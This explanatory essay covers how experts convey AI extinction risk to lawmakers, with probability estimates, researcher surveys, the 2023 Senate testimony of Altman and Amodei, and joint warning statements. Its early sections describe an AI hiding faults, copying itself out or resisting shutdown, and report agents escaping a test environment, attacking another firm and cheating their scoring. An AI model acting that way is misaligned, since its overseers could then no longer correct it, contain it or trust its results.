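# Telling the public and lawmakers about existential risk from AI: candour, strategy and the ethics of tailoring the message

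## Who thinks AI could cause extinction, and who needs to know

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Some people who build and study advanced AI put the chance at one in ten or higher. Others put it near zero or doubt that anyone can estimate it. Since 2023, people from both camps have presented their views to parliaments and on television, and those who are worried have disagreed with one another about how plainly to speak there.

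Their disagreement comes down to what a researcher or company head who believes that AI may kill everyone should say in a ten-minute meeting with a legislator who has no technical training. The answer depends largely on what exactly the speaker fears, because people use the word "doom" for several different things.

### The claim at issue

The fear concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. No such system exists yet, according to Business Today's *Machine vs. man*. Developers train a modern system by adjusting it repeatedly until it behaves well on the tasks they set, rather than writing its goals by hand. Alignment means making the resulting goals and behaviour match what developers or users intend.

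Poor alignment in a weak system is a nuisance, because developers notice the fault and retrain the system. A system much cleverer than its developers might anticipate the retraining. It couldn't finish its task if people altered it or switched it off, so it would have a reason to hide the fault or copy itself elsewhere. If that worked, people could no longer correct or stop it, which researchers call loss of control.

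AI could cause human extinction without malice. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an early essay by Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, which argues that the likelier danger is a machine that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes people out in pursuit of something else, since most goals can use resources that humans now use. A small real incident lends the idea some support. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their isolated environment during an OpenAI cybersecurity test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that about 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to cheat it.

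Many sceptics doubt that an AI able to break into computers could go on to kill people. Optimists in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) argue that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and run things in the physical world, which gives people a chance to step in. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, makes the narrower point in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that assembling a working virus depends on sequence, temperature and order, and that one misplaced piece ruins the whole. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, in the same article, finds it easy to imagine a cleverer AI tricking a human into building and releasing one, and neither man can point to a test that would settle the disagreement.

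Misuse is a different danger, in which an AI does exactly as it is told and helps someone with bad intentions, for instance to make a biological weapon. A more obedient system makes this problem worse. Present harms, such as deepfakes and biased decisions, are a third category and already happen with ordinary systems. Legislators need these distinctions because the remedies differ. Screening customers and filtering requests can reduce misuse, but they do little about a system that its own makers cannot control. The Los Angeles Times reports that in the late summer of 2026, California's governor signed bills on independent verification of AI systems and a registry of AI auditors, while Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence. A legislator who had heard only about deepfakes would not understand the purpose of Sanders's proposal.

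### Recorded estimates

Most of the best-known figures appear in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026). International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* adds a newer statement by Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI. Several others come from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the most convenient source, but those rows are second-hand because it repeats numbers from lists kept by Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI.

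| Who | When | What the number refers to | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, independent scientist | undated | AI causes human extinction | 10–20% | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | 10% "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate" | International Business Times |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | undated | "the risk", in a passage about extinction | as high as 20% | Axios |
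| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2025 | things go "really, really badly" | 25% | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, alignment lead at Anthropic | September 2026 | human extinction within the next decade | over 10% | Axios |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | autumn 2026 | human extinction | at least 10% | SMARTmania |
| Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | autumn 2026 | human extinction | about 50% | SMARTmania |
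| Yoshua Bengio, independent scientist | 2025 or earlier | "doom", undefined | 20% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, campaigner | 2025 or earlier | "doom", undefined | over 95% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Yann LeCun, deep-learning pioneer | 2025 or earlier | "doom", undefined | under 0.01% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |

These numbers measure different things. Amodei's 25 per cent covers outcomes that he considers very bad, some of which people might survive. Hubinger's figure covers ten years, while Hinton's older range has no end date. Hubinger also said that "the risk from present models is low". Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* includes this qualifier, which the table cannot show.

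Estimates also change as second-hand lists repeat them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, drawing on Wikipedia, gives Hinton's estimate as 50 per cent, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives Musk's as 10 to 30. Anyone who passes such a figure to a legislator should also state the event, the time span and the date, and include Hinton's remark to the BBC that "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

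Some people decline to give a probability, for opposite reasons. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, told Scripps News that the death of literally everyone is "the most likely outcome". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects in the same article that scientific claims must be falsifiable, and she likens unfalsifiable claims to religious argument. LeCun's figure amounts to a confident forecast that the danger is negligible, whereas Khlaaf argues that the doomsday claim cannot yet be tested against evidence.

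### What researchers think when somebody asks them

Surveys matter because a handful of famous names could be unrepresentative in either direction. AI Impacts, a research group, has run the longest series, questioning AI researchers since 2016. It gathered answers for its latest round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in leading venues, received 2,052 responses (about 10 per cent) and analysed 1,580. On the general question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance.

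The 2023 round is now mostly useful for comparison. Its question, as reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. The median has since doubled, while the mean has risen by only about two points. A campaigner who tells a legislator that researchers' fear of extinction has doubled is citing a real number but giving the wrong impression, especially as the question also counts disempowerment that leaves people alive.

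Researchers' estimates vary widely around the median of 10 per cent. In the December 2024 answers, a quarter of researchers said 1 per cent or less, and a quarter said 25 per cent or more. Hanania cites these quartiles in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* and concludes that outsiders, who can usually rely on expert consensus, cannot do so here. That seems right about the size of the risk, but less obviously right about whether the risk deserves a legislator's time, since even the lower quartile is a 1 per cent chance of something irreversible.

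Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of its questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes precautions against a different bias, that only worried people would reply. The organisers hid the topic in the invitation, paid respondents and sent many reminders. These steps help with that bias but do not address Dietterich's complaint that the wording of a question can plant the idea it asks about.

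A survey from University College London avoids that problem by asking over 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3 per cent named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use, misinformation or jobs. A further 4 per cent named alignment and control. The two surveys are compatible, because a person can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry most, day to day, about fake videos. A witness would therefore misrepresent AI researchers by saying that extinction is their main worry or that 97 per cent of them dismiss it.

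Other panels have estimated the risk of lesser disasters, and speakers sometimes quote their figures as if they concerned extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a May and June 2026 expert panel on an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the probability of this by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, summarised in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10 per cent likely to turn catastrophic by 2030. However, the study's threshold for a catastrophe was a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. An earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament did ask about extinction, and produced an estimate of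 roughly 3 per cent for the century.

### What plain speech costs, and to whom it is owed

Candour means stating one's actual view, including the part most relevant to the listener's decision, without waiting for the exact question. Some speakers have more to lose from it than others.

Company heads have to consider their investors. Axios reported that Anthropic was weeks from a stock-market listing that could value it at 2 trillion dollars when its researchers began to talk publicly about extinction. Business Today reports that investors sold shares after Amodei called for a slower pace. Critics suspect that such warnings are marketing. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and admit to fear in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post. This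 is one former employee's account, but if he is right, those executives have not been candid, even if each of their public statements was true.

Employees can lose a salary, a shareholding and their influence on the work. Hinton resigned from Google so that he could speak freely about the risks. Others stay in their jobs and speak with caveats. In interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published, Nanda said he would leave if he did not think his work reduced the danger, and his colleague Mary Phuong invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, so the interviews show what some insiders think but not how common the view is.

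Independent scientists have no employer to embarrass, but some of their colleagues will hear a claim about extinction as Khlaaf does. Campaigners mostly risk not being believed or not being invited back. Soares remarked that people often don't believe he means literally everyone would die. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy wrote in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* that the public had moved on from the subject but Soares had not.

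The duty also applies to sceptics. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible should tell legislators so and explain why, even when others in the room are frightened and agreeing would be easier. A sceptic who privately puts the risk at 1 per cent should not call it zero. Sceptics can have interests too. For example, Jensen Huang, who says that no slowdown will happen, runs Nvidia, which sells AI chips.

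Listeners differ mainly in what they can do with the answer. Investors can move their money. Officials can order tests, and for that they need to know how AI could cause extinction more than how likely it is. The public can vote and press its representatives. In a September 2026 Data for Progress poll reported by Common Dreams, 68 per cent of likely voters backed the proposal by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and prohibit superintelligence. Legislators decide whether such a proposal becomes law, usually with little time and no way to check what a witness tells them, so they depend most on what the witness chooses to bring up.

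### Three ways to spend the ten minutes

Tailoring means choosing which true points to make, and how to word them, based on who is listening. It becomes misleading when those points together create a false belief. Three positions on how much tailoring a speaker may do have recurred in disputes since 2023. A researcher might, for example, put the chance of extinction at 20 per cent, mostly through loss of control.

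One position is that researchers should tell everyone their whole view. The researcher opens with the 20 per cent, explains that nobody yet knows how to keep a superintelligence under control, and names the policy she wants, even if that is a ban. Soares speaks this way. The argument for this approach is that legislators cannot weigh a danger nobody has described to them, and that they will trust a witness less if they later find she said something starker elsewhere. The drawback is that a legislator may stop listening in the first minute.

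Another option is to lead with what the audience can accept. The researcher starts with the attack on Hugging Face or with biological weapons, asks for testing and reporting rules, and raises extinction once she has gained some trust or when the legislator asks. Her defenders would say that a modest law that passes protects more people than a speech that nobody believes. But she has only ten minutes and may never get to extinction, the risk that worries her most. The legislator would then vote for a modest law believing that it meets her concern.

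The most cautious position is to say only what is widely agreed. Under this rule, the researcher keeps her own estimate of 20 per cent to herself and reports that estimates vary enormously, that half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave at least 10 per cent, and that 72 per cent wanted more safety research. This keeps her from presenting a personal guess as the judgement of a profession. It also leaves her very little to say about policy, because the same researchers split almost evenly on what pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic: 34 per cent chose faster, 29 per cent the current pace and 34 per cent slower. If every worried expert follows the rule, a legislator may meet a dozen of them without learning what any of them expects to happen.

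## What Sam Altman and Dario Amodei told the Senate in 2023

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a United States senator asked Sam Altman, who was under oath, what his biggest nightmare about AI was. Eight years earlier, Altman had written that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but he answered with his views on employment. Anyone can check the official transcript to see how the discussion moved away from extinction and who allowed it to.

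### The nightmare question

Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee's hearing on rules for AI. Altman appeared with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and long-standing critic of the AI industry. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal began by playing a clone of his voice reading a speech written by ChatGPT. He then cited disinformation, housing discrimination, fraud and deepfakes as dangers, and said that "perhaps the biggest nightmare" was the loss of huge numbers of jobs.

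Senator Richard Blumenthal came back to jobs in his first round of questions. He quoted Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then told him, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". He finished by asking both what Altman's biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the worry about employment.

Altman answered only the second question, about jobs. He expected a significant effect that nobody could predict in detail, but he was very optimistic about the jobs of the future. He called GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, "a tool, not a creature". He neither accepted nor corrected Blumenthal's reading of his sentence. Montgomery talked about retraining workers. Marcus ended his answer on jobs by saying he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear. He added that Altman "never told us what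 his worst fear actually is" and that it was "germane to find out".

Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in many ways, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". Blumenthal thanked him, and the next senator, Josh Hawley, began by chatting with Altman about Missouri. A news report on the PBS website said Altman had "mostly avoided specifics" when pressed on his worst fear.

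Altman had been specific about the danger before the hearing. The sentence that Blumenthal read out comes from the February 2015 blog post in which Altman described a machine wiping people out through indifference, and it has nothing to do with employment. In January 2023, four months before the hearing, he told an interviewer at a technology investors' event that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". A month later he published "Planning for AGI and Beyond", about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. He wrote that some in the field considered the risks fictitious, but that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential".

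Altman's prepared statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), covers privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and the labour market. He promises increasing caution with stronger systems, and tests for capabilities that could be "significantly destabilizing for public safety and national security". He does not mention extinction, but the forty-seventh of his fifty notes cites "Planning for AGI and Beyond", which reveals more about his fears than his answers to the senators did.

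### What else the senators heard that morning

Extinction came up once more when Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology, on purpose or by accident, "to kill all of us", and to propose two or three reforms in plain English. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable systems, safety tests and independent audits. He tied the tests to Kennedy's assumption, and his example was a test of whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and get out of its developer's computers. Few people would want such a test unless they worried about loss of control, but Altman did not say how seriously he took the danger.

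That left some senators puzzled about the remedy. Lindsey Graham, who liked the idea of a licence, asked Altman why he was so willing to have an agency. Altman replied that OpenAI had been clear about the downsides. Mazie Hirono couldn't picture a licensing scheme for something so vast, and pointed out that a rule requiring labels on AI-generated images would not need one. Altman agreed that existing models didn't require a new licensing agency. He came closest to giving his reason when he said he wanted it for the approach to AGI, which he thought governments should treat as seriously as other very powerful technologies.

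Towards the end, Hawley read out the harms he had noted: lost jobs, lost privacy, manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions, and damage to free elections. He asked, "Did I miss anything?" and went straight on to a question about a six-month pause in AI development, and nobody added to the list.

Marcus noted that the hearing had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk", though he didn't think AI had reached that point yet. Given a last word shortly afterwards, Altman said it was appropriate that the session had focused on current risks, but that more capable systems were "maybe not super far" away and deserved discussion too. Blumenthal said that he had talked to Altman privately and agreed. Altman may have been plainer in private, but there is no public record of that conversation, and the other senators had only what he said at the hearing to go on.

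### Amodei's three kinds of risk

Blumenthal's subcommittee met again on 25 July 2023. In the meantime, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman, had signed a one-sentence public statement about extinction, and Blumenthal's language had changed. He told the witnesses that they had described dangers up to "potentially even human extinction". He talked about machines that resist being turned off and said that superhuman AI might be a couple of years away.

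Dario Amodei of Anthropic testified alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both leading AI scientists. Amodei said his written testimony sorted AI's risks by how soon they would arrive. The short-term risks were bias, lost privacy and misinformation. In the medium term, people might misuse systems that had become good at science and engineering. The long-term question was whether models might "threaten humanity as they become truly autonomous".

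Amodei then devoted his opening remarks to medium-term risks, particularly biological weapons. He said that making such a weapon involves some steps that nobody can look up on Google or in a textbook. Anthropic had found that current AI tools could fill in some of these steps. He warned of a substantial risk that, if progress continued in a straight line, the tools would fill in all of them within two to three years, and many more people could carry out large-scale attacks. Anthropic had briefed government officials, who found the results disquieting. Amodei asked Congress to secure the supply of advanced chips, to require safety tests before any new model's release, and to fund research on how to test.

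An obvious reason for this choice is that Amodei had evidence of the biological risk. Anthropic had studied it and could estimate its timing, whereas nobody could show a senator an AI that had escaped human control. He still raised the long-term risk when Blumenthal asked about countermeasures, saying that truly autonomous models were further off than two or three years but "might not be a whole lot more than that", and that he worried about being ready in time.

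On a podcast that October, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent. Like his later 25 per cent, this figure covers more than extinction. It combines failures of the AI itself, misuse by people or states, and conflicts that AI might set off. It therefore doesn't show, as critics sometimes imply, that he hid a one-in-four chance of extinction from the Senate in July. He had described misuse to the Senate at length, and no public record shows whether he already had a number in mind. Still, an attentive senator would have learned that autonomous AI might threaten humanity, and roughly when, but not that he put the chance of civilisational catastrophe at one in ten or more. His term "long-term" also sounds less pressing than he meant it to, if the long term began only a few years away.

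### Two witnesses who named extinction

Russell's written testimony to the same senators on the same day shows that a witness could name extinction without neglecting present harms. In the one-page summary of *Written Testimony*, he writes that people do not know how to control AGI, and that building it would therefore bring potential catastrophic risks "up to and including human extinction". He covers bias and the other harms of existing systems in a separate section.

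Russell also explains where the danger comes from. Developers train a language model to imitate human writing, and people write with purposes, such as winning an argument, selling something or persuading someone to marry them. The model may pick up those purposes too, and its developers have no way to find out which ones. His example is a version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that declared its love to a reporter and kept returning to the subject however often he changed it. In his spoken testimony, Russell compared humanity to someone who receives an email from an alien civilisation announcing its arrival and sends back an out-of-office reply. A senator with no technical training could follow all of this. Russell had spent a decade on the problem of control and, unlike Altman and Amodei, did not run a company.

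Four months later the Senate's majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held a forum titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Malo Bourgon, chief executive of MIRI, where Soares is president, attended. In his *Written statement*, Bourgon (2023) uses the example of chess to argue that once scientists automate a mental task, computers soon surpass the best humans at it, and he sees no reason to expect an exception for scientific research, persuasion or plotting to gain power. Developers, he adds, don't understand even their current systems. He concludes that if they build smarter-than-human AI before anyone has solved alignment, the most likely outcome is human extinction.

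Bourgon's claim is conditional. He states that present-day systems pose no existential threat and that alignment is probably solvable, though perhaps only after generations of work. He also considers his audience, mentioning early in the statement that his wife's graphic-design business may fail because of AI image generators. Many senators would have heard similar stories from their constituents. His requests begin with things Congress could do soon: a register of advanced chips, more money to enforce export controls, and mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities, with the results going to a government institute. They end with an international coalition that would agree not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. He also explains what the register is for, so readers can see why he wants it.

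Candour was easier for Bourgon than for Altman, because the forum's title had already raised the subject and Bourgon's institute sells no AI products. He also held a starker view than Altman, so one shouldn't expect them to use the same words. But Altman could have matched his statement to his belief, as Bourgon did. He could have said in one sentence, for instance, that he thought future systems might kill everyone, that he was unsure how likely this was, and that he wanted licences for that reason.

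### Whether the omission mattered

The first complaint against Altman is that he left out extinction, the main reason to license AI developers, when senators were weighing whether to do so. Montgomery opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest. Her position was sensible for the harms Hawley listed, since Congress can regulate election advertising or hiring software without licensing anybody. Licensing developers makes most sense if some systems are too dangerous for a company to release, or even build, on its own judgement. Altman's omission therefore weakened the case for his own proposal and made his testimony less candid.

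Altman also did not correct Blumenthal, who had the right sentence in front of him but took it to be about jobs. Altman was the only person in the room who knew for certain that this reading was wrong. A witness who hears two questions at once under live questioning may fairly forget the first, but Marcus reminded Altman of it within minutes, and he had prepared his written statement in advance. In written questions sent after the hearing, Kennedy asked what Congress should consider above all when writing AI laws. Altman (2023) had signed the extinction statement by the time he replied on 22 June, in *Questions for the Record*, but he began with the laws that already cover AI in medicine, education and employment.

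Altman's defenders can correctly say that nobody explicitly asked him whether AI might kill everyone, but Kennedy told the witnesses to assume it might, and Blumenthal asked about a nightmare. Legislators without technical training can't be expected to phrase the question better than that, and a rule that witnesses need only answer perfectly worded questions would most favour well-informed witnesses who say little. The defence suits Amodei much better, since he brought up the threat to humanity himself.

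A second defence is that Altman did mention long-term risk. He spoke of harm to the world, AGI, and models that copy themselves. Someone who already knew the debate would have recognised what he meant, but most of the senators didn't know it. When Richard Durbin, the chairman of the full committee, looked back over the testimony, he picked out Altman's phrase that things "can go quite wrong", which could also describe much smaller harms.

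The best point in Altman's favour is that Blumenthal, the chairman, was speaking of extinction himself ten weeks later, so any false impression was short-lived, at least in his case. It is less clear that Altman deserves the credit, because Blumenthal named the July witnesses' testimony and the warnings of many other experts as his sources. Altman's signature on the joint statement presumably helped, but it also makes his vagueness in the Senate harder to explain. He was willing to warn publicly of extinction at the end of May, so fear of sounding extreme can't have been a decisive reason to avoid the word two weeks earlier.

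After OpenAI insiders complained in June 2024 of a reckless race for dominance, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman. They quoted his 2023 testimony that it was "vital" for AI companies to follow safety requirements, and also cited the extinction statement. Legislators can hold a company head to what he says under oath, but the hearing had produced very little testimony about extinction.

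### What the law requires of a witness

None of this comes close to a crime. Section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code forbids anyone dealing with the federal government from knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement, or concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". A fact is material if it could influence the government's decision. For Congress, the section applies to administrative matters and to investigations or reviews conducted under a committee's authority, so lawyers could argue over whether it covers every hearing on possible legislation. Witnesses who testify under oath, as Altman did, are also subject to the perjury law.

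Courts have read the word "conceal" narrowly. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), the federal appeals court in Washington threw out the concealment convictions of an official who had not told government ethics officers the full story of his dealings with a lobbyist. The judges held that silence breaks the law only if a specific legal duty requires the person to disclose the fact, and that general standards of good conduct do not create such a duty. No law requires a Senate witness to volunteer his forecasts, so keeping quiet about his worst fear for humanity when no one has asked about it is very unlikely to count as concealment.

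Evasive answers get similar protection. *Bronston v. United States* (1973) concerned a film producer's testimony at a bankruptcy hearing. A lawyer asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had once had one for about six months. That was true, but it left out the personal account he had kept for years. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned his perjury conviction, reasoning that if a witness gives a true answer to a different question, the questioner has to notice and ask again. Several appeals courts have since applied the same reasoning to section 1001.

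The May 2023 hearing was very similar. When asked about his nightmare, Altman gave what was, as far as anyone knows, his honest view of jobs. Marcus noticed and in effect asked again, and Altman's second answer was vague but true. He would have been in more legal danger if he had told Blumenthal that the 2015 sentence was about employment, because that would have been a false statement about what he had meant. A witness who thinks AI may well kill everyone would run the same risk by denying that belief when a senator asked outright. Prosecutors would still have to prove what the witness believed, which is hard without private messages or earlier remarks. The law therefore covers lying but not most misleading omissions, so preventing those depends on witnesses' ethics and senators' persistence in asking.

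### Altman's return in 2025

Altman next appeared before Congress on 8 May 2025, at a hearing of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers as "largely friendly and deferential" and the hearing as being about beating China in AI. Altman stressed that badly considered rules must not slow America's efforts. He said it would be "disastrous" to require companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI. Two years earlier he had told Kennedy that, if he were king for a day, he would first create an agency that could grant and revoke licences.

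Critics saw a change in what Altman said about danger as well as in what he proposed. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused him of a "pivot to jingoism" and of acting as though AI had no major downside, not even unemployment. Mowshowitz wants strong rules on advanced AI and is hostile to Altman's position, but he is right that Altman's policy proposals had changed.

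The record doesn't show that Altman had come to think AI was safer. In July 2025, two months after the hearing, he told a Federal Reserve conference about three kinds of danger that he found scary, including loss of control. He had not withdrawn the 2015 essay or the 2023 statement. He had also made a version of the argument about China in 2023. When Senator Peter Welch asked him then what could go wrong with a new agency, the first danger he named was slowing American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He raised this as a caution while asking for licensing, but by 2025 it had become his main message.

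His advice to Congress and his emphasis had changed, the advice to the reverse of what it had been, but his view of the risk, so far as he has stated it in public, had stayed much the same. He may have had good reasons. Someone can still fear a technology and decide that licensing would be slow, would be captured by the largest firms, or would hand the lead to a less careful rival. But senators who remembered the first hearing would need to know whether he had changed his mind about the danger or only about the remedy, and they would have struggled to tell, because in 2023 he had never told them how great he thought the danger was.

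## Short joint warnings: what they say and what they leave out

Two weeks after Altman told the Senate that AI could "go quite wrong", he signed a 22-word statement that the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. The signatories ask the world to make reducing the danger of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside other large threats such as nuclear war and pandemics.

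More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the statement, as Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Hinton and Bengio. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also mentions professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. Meta's leaders did not sign, and neither did LeCun, who led AI research there, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in risk of extinction* (2023).

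Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, kept the statement to one sentence so that experts who might disagree on specifics could all sign it. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* (2023) repeats this explanation from the New York Times, along with his remark that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* gives the purpose as "common knowledge". A scientist may fear extinction and suspect that her colleagues do too, yet keep quiet because she can't be sure. She has less reason to keep quiet once she sees their names on a public list and knows that they can see hers. The organisers also hoped to move the subject into the Overton window, the range of political positions that people can voice without being dismissed as extreme.

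A single sentence leaves a great deal open. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent can sign it, as can someone who puts it at 90. It gives no date or remedy. It also specifies no mechanism, so one signatory may have been thinking of loss of control and another of a terrorist with an AI-designed virus. It leaves out present harms too, and Hendrycks had to explain on Twitter that he also cared about bias and misinformation. In a post that TIME quoted, he wrote that societies can manage several risks at once, so the answer is "yes/and" rather than "either/or".

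People soon added claims that the statement had left out. The center headed its own press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". This headline compares the sizes of two risks, whereas the signatories had compared priorities. A person could easily accept one comparison and reject the other.

### What each extra claim costs

People sign a joint text only if they can accept every claim in it. Each added claim may therefore lose signatories, but cutting claims to keep them tells readers less. Suppose two heads of AI companies and eight scientists are considering a warning. All ten agree that reducing the risk of extinction should be a priority. Seven, including both company heads, would add that the chance of extinction is at least 10 per cent. Five, all scientists, would add that governments should ban superintelligence for now. Only four accept all three claims.

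| Claims in the invented text | Signatures | Company heads who sign |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | 10 | 2 |
| Priority and 10 per cent | 7 | 2 |
| Priority and ban | 5 | 0 |
| Priority, 10 per cent and ban | 4 | 0 |

Calling for a ban would lose the organiser half of the ten signatures, including those of the two people a legislator is most likely to recognise, but a statement that all ten would sign contains nothing a legislator could turn into law. One of the five who favour a ban doubts the 10 per cent figure, but may think a much smaller chance would justify a ban. Including the figure would lose her signature even though she wants the strongest action.

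In March 2023, two months before the statement, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, circulated a letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Bengio and Russell signed it, but according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, leaders of AI companies, with the exception of Elon Musk, did not support it. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, which named a worse outcome but asked for no restrictions, so they were evidently more willing to warn of extinction than to support a pause.

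### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute went further on 22 October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until a broad consensus of scientists holds that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. A legislator can tell what the signatories want and under what conditions they would drop the demand. Drafting the law would still be hard, since somebody would have to decide what counts as a consensus and which research counts as developing superintelligence.

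The statement mentions extinction at the end of a paragraph of context, after economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and threats to national security, rather than in the demand itself. A person could therefore support the ban out of concern for jobs or human dignity, which may help to explain the unusual mix of supporters. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at the launch, including Hinton, Prince Harry and former Trump aide Steve Bannon. Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed. The Future of Life Institute later listed 134,015 signatures. Some signatories hold much starker views than the text requires. One wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) that if anyone builds superintelligence, "probably everyone on the planet literally dies".

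The institute's announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, opens by naming scientists, politicians, broadcasters and actors, and its list of leading names includes no head of a major AI company. Their absence doesn't prove that any of them refused to sign, but several of these companies say superintelligence is their goal, so a chief executive who signed would have been asking the government to ban what their own company is trying to build.

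The United States did not adopt a prohibition in the following year. Senator Sanders proposed one in September 2026, but it is unclear how much the statement contributed to his proposal. Even much weaker measures stalled. Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 opinion article, that no federal law specifically required AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government.

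### What the companies' own employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then develop faster than people can understand or control. No company or country wants to slow down alone, because its rivals would overtake it. The employees therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the companies want neutral, government-backed rules, with a way to verify that everyone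 is slowing down.

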